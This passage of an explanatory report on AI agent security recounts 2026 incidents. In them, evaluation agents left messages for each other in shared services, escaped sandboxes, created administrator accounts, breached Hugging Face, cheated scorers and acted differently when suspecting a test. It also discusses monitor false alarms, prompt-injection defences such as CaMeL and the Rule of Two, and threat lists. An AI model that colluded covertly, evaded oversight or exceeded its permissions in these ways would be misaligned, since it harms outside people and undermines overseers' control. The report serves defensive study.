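The second addition is a list of every service that one agent can write to and another can read. Agents could create folders in OpenAI's package store and put a sentence in a folder name, though nobody had designed the store for conversation. Calendars, error logs and shared spreadsheets could also carry messages. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test also left messages for one another. With 1,200 agents on one such service, there are 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, possible routes from one agent to another, and a diagram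 that shows each agent alone in its sandbox omits all of them.

These channels also connect agents that never run at the same time. The agents of 19 July used material that was several days old, so a misbehaving agent can keep influencing others after it is shut down, until somebody finds and removes what it wrote. For the office assistants, the material to remove would be notes, drafts and files in any shared folder.

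Finally, the threat model must cover what agents can do as a group, since tests usually measure one agent at a time. METR thinks that the agents on the board reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some experiments required one agent to end its run while others watched what happened. OpenAI warns that agents working together can combine weaknesses and permissions into a path that nobody notices when assessing each one separately. A firm that approves a mail assistant and a payments assistant separately has not tested what the two can do together.

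## How is harmful behaviour noticed?

The agents in the incidents of 2026 left plenty of evidence, but the people running them were slow to recognise it. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice that its agents were targeting real people. Ten weeks passed between the first message among OpenAI's agents and the company's discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's four cases went unnoticed for about seven months.

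### Why the discoveries came late

In the UK test, agents began acting outside their task on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI attributes the delay to its reliance on general security monitoring, which detected the unusual traffic after the fact. There was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The institute had allowed internet use, so that alone could not raise an alarm, and the discovery depended partly on the agent's choice of Tor.

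OpenAI had more warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network for openings. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced this to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the package store, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that someone or something had taken it over with administrator rights. The evaluations resumed after repairs.

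Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Each had an innocent explanation by itself. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for openings, and a broken server needs repair. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, so they couldn't connect the takeover with the earlier signs.

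On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. The investigation that exposed the agents began only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual use of the store's credentials. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI had triggered the 19 July alert, and no alarm had led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face itself.

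OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

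The incidents could go unnoticed in the records because of a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Fortune (2026) points out that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on the risks of frontier models would have required them to tell even a government. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, Anthropic might not have searched its own records that summer.

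### What each kind of detection examines

Developers can look for harmful behaviour before a release, during a run or long afterwards.

| Kind of detection | What it examines | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Behaviour in staged tasks | Before customers use the model |
| Network monitoring | Where data goes, and how much | During the run |
| Action monitoring | Tool calls and their results | Before or just after each call |
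| Reasoning monitoring | The chain of thought | During the run, sometimes before the agent acts |
| Transcript review | The stored record of a run | After the run |
| Change tracking | Memory, accounts, permissions and settings | When one of them changes |

The planted note about a supplier's new bank account leads the office assistant to pay a thief six weeks later. A network monitor would record a normal connection to the firm's bank. An action monitor might flag the payment because the account was new. The assistant's reasoning would probably look sensible, since the assistant was relying on its notes. The best chance to catch the theft was when the note was planted, because change tracking could have alerted somebody that an outside email had altered a supplier's bank details. A dated history of the notes would also help the firm avoid blaming the model for a fault in the assistant's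 memory.

Changes to accounts are easier to judge than an agent's conduct, because checking whether a person requested a new administrator account doesn't require working out what the agent intended. OpenAI's agents gave themselves two such accounts in the package store on 26 June. Responders found an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the store had stopped working. An alert for each new administrator could have exposed the takeover nine days sooner.

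*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reasoning is worth monitoring because a model that writes out its reasoning does more of its important computation in ordinary language, which people and other models can read. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote openly about cheating and ways to deceive the automated scorer.

Since the incidents, both companies have extended live monitoring to more of their tests and training. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

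Transcript review is slower, but it can find behaviour that nobody knew to look for when the agent ran, if the transcript was kept. UK AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs this way, using automated scans and expert readers. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators choose which parts of an agent's work to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

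Staff can also notice problems while a model is still in training. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking and discarded three days of training.

### Most alarms about rare behaviour are false

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

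If r is the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are right = rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

When harm is rare, reducing the false alarm rate helps far more than catching a larger share of harmful runs. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, a monitor that caught every harmful run would still be right in only about 1% of its alarms. A monitor that caught 95% of harmful runs but wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless ones would be right in about half of its alarms.

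These rates have to be measured over whole runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of single actions, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Agents often take many more actions than that. The run Anthropic studied most closely in the Opus 4.7 incident had more than 2,000.

Someone who gets a hundred false alarms for each real one will be tempted to dismiss them all. Anthropic describes a related problem in monitoring its training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use for too long.

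The usual remedy is to review in stages. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks the 10,094 flagged runs, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless runs remain, which is few enough for a team to read. However, the two stages together miss about ten harmful runs instead of five. The second monitor also has to make different mistakes from the first, so it should examine different evidence, such as network records when the first monitor reads the agent's reasoning.

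Anthropic's large search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. Claude did not review the transcripts that the scan left out, so the finding that there were no other serious incidents also depends on the scan.

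Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring the chain of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions. This objection is good where harm is rare, as it probably is in most office work, but weaker for the tests in which these incidents happened. In the UK exercise, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs. The monitor in the example would have raised about 11 alarms, nine or ten of them correct. Evaluators can reasonably stop a dangerous test at the first alarm, but a firm that stopped its office assistant's jobs in the same way would interrupt about a hundred harmless jobs for each harmful one.

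### Would today's monitors have caught the incidents?

Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it had by late August would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

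This result probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the agents continue.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its new live monitor for sandbox escapes reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The table shows how the others would have performed. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, checks an agent's actions before they run. The offline monitor reads stored transcripts and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions.

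| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live filters against hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode: share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

Where a monitor did badly, it had probably taken the activity for part of a permitted exercise.

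The hacking filters' perfect record is less useful than it looks because they were triggered by the instructions at the start of each run, which described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped the test before the agent did anything wrong. When Anthropic applied the filters only to the agents' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, many of them from before the agent had reached the internet. These filters protect the public from people who want to hack, but they can't tell whether testers asked for the hacking, so testers turn them off. A hacking test therefore needs a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise.

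All of these results come from transcripts that Anthropic had already read, so it knew what had gone wrong in them. A stronger test would mix new incidents with thousands of ordinary runs and count both the incidents caught and the false alarms.

### What tests before release can miss

Anthropic tested every model before releasing it, but those tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Its standard tests now include such an exercise, in which a well-behaved agent should give up and report the problem.

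Another new test uses ordinary programming and data work that an agent can't finish without breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, so the problem isn't limited to hacking exercises or to the newest models.

Earlier tests had shown a sign of the problem, but it was too weak for Anthropic to tell from chance. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other did not, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The gap was within the range Anthropic had seen between previous training runs, and employees found the second version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake.

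Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Anthropic ran its new hacking exercise 150 times. Testers can partly compensate for having too few runs by creating conditions that provoke the behaviour, such as an impossible task, but they have to think of those conditions first.

Some behaviour also takes longer to develop than a test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review Anthropic carried out before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should keep testing before release but rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

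### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts how a model will behave in real work only if the model treats the test like real work. Staged scenarios often contain clues that they are staged. For example, a language model wrote the messages from simulated people in Anthropic's simulations, and Anthropic concedes that they can read that way.

A model may behave better than it otherwise would when it treats a situation as a likely alignment test, and the UK institute could not rule this out for the newer Claude models. It may behave worse when it treats its environment as fake, because then no real person would be harmed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 seemed to do this in Anthropic's hacking exercise. Test recognition can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and it is difficult to correct a score for this without knowing which effect is larger.

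Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while attacking real people. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should be interpreted more cautiously. AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three earlier Anthropic models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

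Evaluators often check the chain of thought for signs that a model has recognised a test. But models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and what they write can depend on who they expect to read it. Mythos 5, for instance, was more willing to admit that its actions might do harm when Anthropic said that no outside observer would see the answer.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while acting as before. Anthropic tries to avoid such rewards, but found this year that some training runs had accidentally included them. The company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, partly to fix the cause.

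An agent's written reasoning is still valuable for finding runs to investigate. If an agent writes about breaking into a server, for example, that warns its developers. Reassuring reasoning should count for less. If an agent writes that it is in a simulation while its tool calls are reaching public internet addresses, an investigator should conclude from the addresses that it is acting on the real internet.

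## What limits the damage when an agent goes wrong?

Training and monitoring sometimes fail, so a firm also needs limits that hold after an agent has gone wrong. Bounding an agent means restricting what it can do, whatever it intends. A payment cap at the bank works the same way whether a thief has hijacked the office assistant, the assistant has misread a bill, or it is trying to clear the overdue list by any means. The cap also blocks genuine large payments, and every limit in this section has a similar drawback.

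### Least agency

Least agency is the rule that an agent gets only the autonomy and permissions its task needs. It extends the older rule of least privilege, which covers what a program may access, by also limiting how much an agent may decide by itself.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within its permissions, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A payment cap wouldn't prevent this. The agent's authority has to depend on the task, so that routine invoices go through and any new commitment goes to a person.

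The firm could start by narrowing the office assistant's payment tool. The tool would accept only the number of an approved invoice and take the account and amount from the accounting system rather than from the assistant. A hijacked assistant could still pay a real bill too early, but it couldn't enter a thief's account number.

The firm could also issue credentials that expire. If the assistant pays bills for one hour on Fridays, a credential limited to that hour is useless for the other 167 hours of the week. The assistant should also have its own account instead of the manager's login, and each job should run with the permissions of the person who requested it. Otherwise, an employee without payment rights could use the assistant's, which is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

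OpenAI suggests comparing designs by the worst outcome an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. With the original tool, the assistant could send the firm's money to a stranger, up to its limit, whereas the worst it can do with the narrow tool is pay every approved invoice at once.

Least agency has a limit, because some jobs, such as answering customers' mail, need a dangerous combination of permissions. Tight permissions also take effort to maintain, and OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

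### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

When a job needs a dangerous combination of permissions, the designer can still limit what outside text can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that general-purpose agents probably can't offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It proposes narrower agents and describes six ways to build them so that untrusted text can't trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it.

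| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
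| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text; ordinary software passes values between them | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and software runs it | Corrupt a value the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the removal |

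Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to email this month's invoices to the accountant. An ordinary agent opens every file, and an instruction in one of them could make it send other documents elsewhere. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still write a file that gets wrongly included in the email, but they could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

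These patterns work by ruling out some jobs. For example, an assistant that must settle its plan before reading a supplier's letter can't carry out a manager's instruction to "follow the steps in the supplier's letter".

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, the most developed of these designs. CaMeL combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where each piece of data came from.

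*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example that fits the office assistant well. The manager asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends a fixed reminder to that address.

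An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the planning model. To get the address, it gives the email to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and may return only text in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records its sources and who may read it, and values computed from tagged values inherit their tags (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The tag on Bob's address therefore records that it came from an outside email.

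Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tag against the firm's policy, which might allow email only to trusted recipients. If the address is already on the firm's contact list, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it asks the manager.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward last month's bank statements. The model that reads the email may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, and the program has no such step. A subtler attack gives the thief's address as Bob's. A system using only the dual LLM pattern would send the reminder to the thief, because the plan is unchanged and only the address is wrong. Willison, who proposed that pattern in 2023, credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw. CaMeL's tags catch the false address unless the thief substitutes another contact whom the firm already trusts.

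The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, that the planning model and the tools work properly, and that someone writes the policies and keeps them up to date. CaMeL doesn't help, for example, if somebody persuades an employee to paste in an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that even when these assumptions hold, information can leak if the tags follow only the data. If a plan takes one of two branches depending on a private note, an attacker who can tell which branch ran learns something about the note, even though none of its text was sent out. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap.

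### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, ran CaMeL's published code on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. This is stronger evidence than the same result would be for a model trained to resist attacks, because an attacker can't change CaMeL's plan by rewording an email that the planning model never reads. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Some of the failures may be due to the adapter the researchers had to use to connect CaMeL to the benchmark.

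Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give a lower estimate of the loss in task completion from CaMeL and similar defences, at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because it counts a task as failed whenever the secure agent would need a person's approval but lets the unprotected agent do anything without asking. In practice, firms often require approval for every risky action by an unprotected agent, so a secure agent that asks only about the doubtful ones could save work. The argument is good, but only for firms that already check their agents' actions.

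Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes security policies into account when it plans. Compared with Fides, an earlier defence of the same type, it completed up to 9% more tasks without help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. Part of the reduction in approvals comes from letting a person approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls, but then has to spot anything hostile in that one reading.

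Several other successors from 2026 deal with particular gaps:

- **Checking the plan in advance.** CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, so a long job may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, for instance to make sure that an approval always comes before a drastic action. If it doesn't, the planning model gets an example of what could go wrong and tries again. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan.
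- **Agents that use a screen.** A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this with programs that averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch the planner had written for real ones. Policies are of little use here, since a click has no fixed meaning.
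- **Teams of agents.** In Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, three agents each ran CaMeL, yet an instruction planted in a database still made one of them email job applicants' details to a stranger. A coordinating agent had put the database text into its request to the next agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. Sending instructions and data separately, with their tags, fixed this. Attack success on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

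The gap between agents is more serious than the 0.2% suggests, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the fix reduced usefulness less with more capable models, so the loss of usefulness from such designs may keep shrinking.

How much usefulness an agent loses to a defence also depends on the benchmark. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, which suits a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on open-ended tasks that change along the way, and GPT-4o lost much of its usefulness under every defence tested. Unlike CaMeL, *Kairos* (2026) refuses the harmful effect and tells the agent to carry on with the rest of the user's request. On AgentDyn, it cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7% with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. When an attack was present, however, the agent finished the user's task 37.1% of the time, compared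 with 55.5% without the defence. A firm might accept that drop to prevent most of the attacks.

### The Rule of Two

Rebuilding an agent around CaMeL is a large project, and many firms want a rule they can apply to the agent they already have. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check.

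Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule covers false payments as well as stolen data. The office assistant has all three properties. The firm could let it read mail only from known senders, keep it away from private data and sensitive systems, or have a person check any message to a new recipient.

According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram illustrating the rule labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because Replit's coding agent read no hostile text, and so had only two of the properties, when it deleted the live database. In its text, Meta more carefully presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection. It says the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions, and tells developers to keep using least privilege.

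A harder problem is that the rule is applied to one agent at a time. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), named after a small operating-system kernel, describes how a team of agents that handles payments can break the rule even though one of its members keeps it, because untrusted text and private data both reach an agent with the power to act. The two office assistants have this weakness, since the thief's new bank details pass between them in a summary. The paper proposes tracing where text and data can flow through the whole team, and passing on only fixed fields, such as an amount, so that no model reads the sender's own wording.

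Memory causes a similar problem by carrying untrusted text between sessions. The rule applies within a session, and Meta treats a fresh session as a clean start. But if the assistant saved a note from an outside email last month, today's session contains untrusted text even if the assistant opens no mail.

### Asking a person

Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two fall back on human approval, which works only if the person checks the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more worrying controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring, and each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused, including only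 about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. Even so, a fall from about 17% early in a session to 5% later is hard to explain except by fatigue. Willison notes that experts are vulnerable too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

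Anthropic's auto mode instead lets an automated check decide, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding their judgment would hardly have helped. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

The check does worse on actions in which a real agent went too far while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 such actions, in which the check missed 17%. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about two in a 500-step job.

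Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some files using a second, malicious package. That looks like an ordinary step in running tests, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

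A firm should therefore save its staff's attention for a few important decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The office manager might approve one list of payments every Friday, showing each amount and recipient, instead of clicking through thirty separate requests.

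### Isolation, undoing and stopping

Network isolation limits which systems an agent can connect to, and therefore which ones it can damage. The office assistant might be allowed to reach only the mail server, the accounting system and the bank. This would stop it from attacking strangers' systems or leaking data through a web address. It could still make a false payment or leak a password in a payment reference, because those use permitted connections.

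Since its agents got online through the package store, OpenAI has been aiming for a design in which breaking into one sandbox or one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured separately and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation.

Making actions reversible also limits harm. The assistant could move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and the bank could hold each payment to a new account for a day. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. If a poisoned note has changed a supplier's account details, the supplier may not complain for weeks. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so private data needs protection before the agent reads it.

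Stopping rules limit agents that keep trying after they are blocked. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent may look for a safer way to do the job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Such a rule would suit an agent like Mythos 5, which tried one email provider after another to get an account. It does not prevent a harmful action that succeeds on the first try.

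Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its permissions. OpenAI treats the two as separate operations because another service may still accept a credential after the task has ended, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way. The agents of 19 July used keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. If the office assistant misbehaves, the firm should end the job, cancel the assistant's access to the mail and the bank, and check for payments still waiting to go out.

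### Instructions and training that make agents stop

The July agents ran without many of the protections that OpenAI's customers get. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In that test, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. This suggests the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

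The reduction OpenAI reports makes agents less likely to attack but doesn't limit what they can do. If 10,000 agents each had a one-in-ten chance of attacking, a 100-fold cut would reduce the expected number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. Ten could still be enough to do serious damage if the agents share a message board. OpenAI measured the combined effect of the harness and the instructions, so a firm that copies only the instructions can't count on the same result.

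In training, OpenAI also increasingly scores its agents on how they do a task as well as whether they finish it. It rewards them for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or giving up safely. Other new exercises teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed credentials.

Giving agents a way to quit a task seems to help, as it did with Anthropic's internal research model. But agents may then give up on tasks they could have finished, and Anthropic's staff found the version of Mythos 5 without this kind of training more usable.

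### Which limits outlast a change in the agent?

The vendor may replace the office assistant's model, and the assistant's notes change every week. The limits differ in how well they work after such changes and in which dangers they cover.

| Measure | Dangers it bounds | Main cost | After a change in memory or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least agency | All three | Setting up permissions; more jobs that stop to ask | Holds if the agent can't edit its own permissions |
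| CaMeL and the design patterns | Goal hijacking, and tool misuse caused by hostile text | Lost tasks; policies to write | Holds for a new reader; a new planner needs testing, and notes need their tags |
| Rule of Two | The worst results of goal hijacking | One property, or a wait for approval | Holds for a new model; a note from outside can break it |
| Human approval | All three, if the person looks | Interruptions | Holds, but a better record may make people less careful |
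| Network isolation | Data theft and attacks on outsiders, from any cause | No open web; upkeep | Holds until an agent finds a flaw in it |
| Reversible actions | All three, if somebody notices in time | Delays | Holds |
| Stopping rules | Repeated attempts, from any cause | Unfinished jobs | Holds |
| Production harness and instructions | Mainly emergent harm | Not reported | Needs testing again |
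| Training to stop safely | Emergent harm | Giving up too early | Belongs to one model; memories may weaken it |

CaMeL's tags record where data came from, but they can be lost when an assistant saves that data for later. Suppose the assistant saves Bob's address in its notes and the harness doesn't save the tag with it. Next month the address looks like the firm's own information, and the policy lets it through. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same failure when agents passed messages to each other. A firm that uses such a system therefore has to store the origin of every note.

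Limits outside the model can also become outdated as attackers adapt. Ruan and colleagues had a language model study each failure of an agent's harness and rewrite the part responsible. The revised harness cut the success rate of indirect injection to 1.0%, memory poisoning to 6.7% and poisoned skills to 10.2%, while the agent still did well on 92% to 95% of ordinary work. Hand-written defences let through 13% to 66% of attacks in the same tests. But a harness that a model rewrites is another part of the agent that changes after the firm has tested it, so that model should not be able to change the bank's payment cap.

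## What should a threat model for an agent contain?

The firm now has to write down which dangers its limits cover and when to check them again. It can start from the lists that security organisations, governments and AI developers have published of what can go wrong with agents. Most of these lists concentrate on attackers. The most detailed account of danger from the model itself leaves out misuse and honest mistakes, so the firm needs to combine parts of several lists for its office assistant.

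### OWASP's ten categories

The best-known list is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says it took more than a year and drew on input from over 100 researchers, companies and users. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business and the security company Zenity. Some of these organisations also publish their own threat lists, so agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks.

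The descriptions below are based on Microsoft's summary, and the last column gives the cases that OWASP's leaders cited at the launch.

| Category | What goes wrong | Case cited |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits credentials or permissions that the agent has inherited | None |
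| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with an outside tool, plugin or update | The attack through GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that does harm | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later work | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
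| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and tools | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable | None |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts or falls under an attacker's control, and does harm outside its scope | Replit |

Six of the ten categories had a named case, but EchoLeak, the GitHub attack and Amazon Q did no known damage, and Lemkin recovered the data lost in the Replit deletion. The AutoGPT case, which *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) credits to the company Positive Security, showed that a web page could make an early open-source agent run hostile commands. These cases show that the dangers are possible, but not how common they are.

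The evidence has grown since then. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* compares two editions of another OWASP report. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists known vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breaches for nearly every category. In March 2026, for example, PyPI hosted a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models. It was available for three hours, and there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims is probably much smaller, since security companies also download new packages to check them.

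### Attackers, or the agent itself?

MITRE ATLAS, run by a US nonprofit research organisation, describes attackers in more detail. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques in the September 2025 version. Zenity helped add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents, including poisoning the context an agent works from. MITRE (2026) reports that a project to extend the collection has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies.

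A security team can use ATLAS to follow an attack stage by stage and look for a point to interrupt it. But ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it doesn't naturally cover an agent that deletes a database when there is no attacker.

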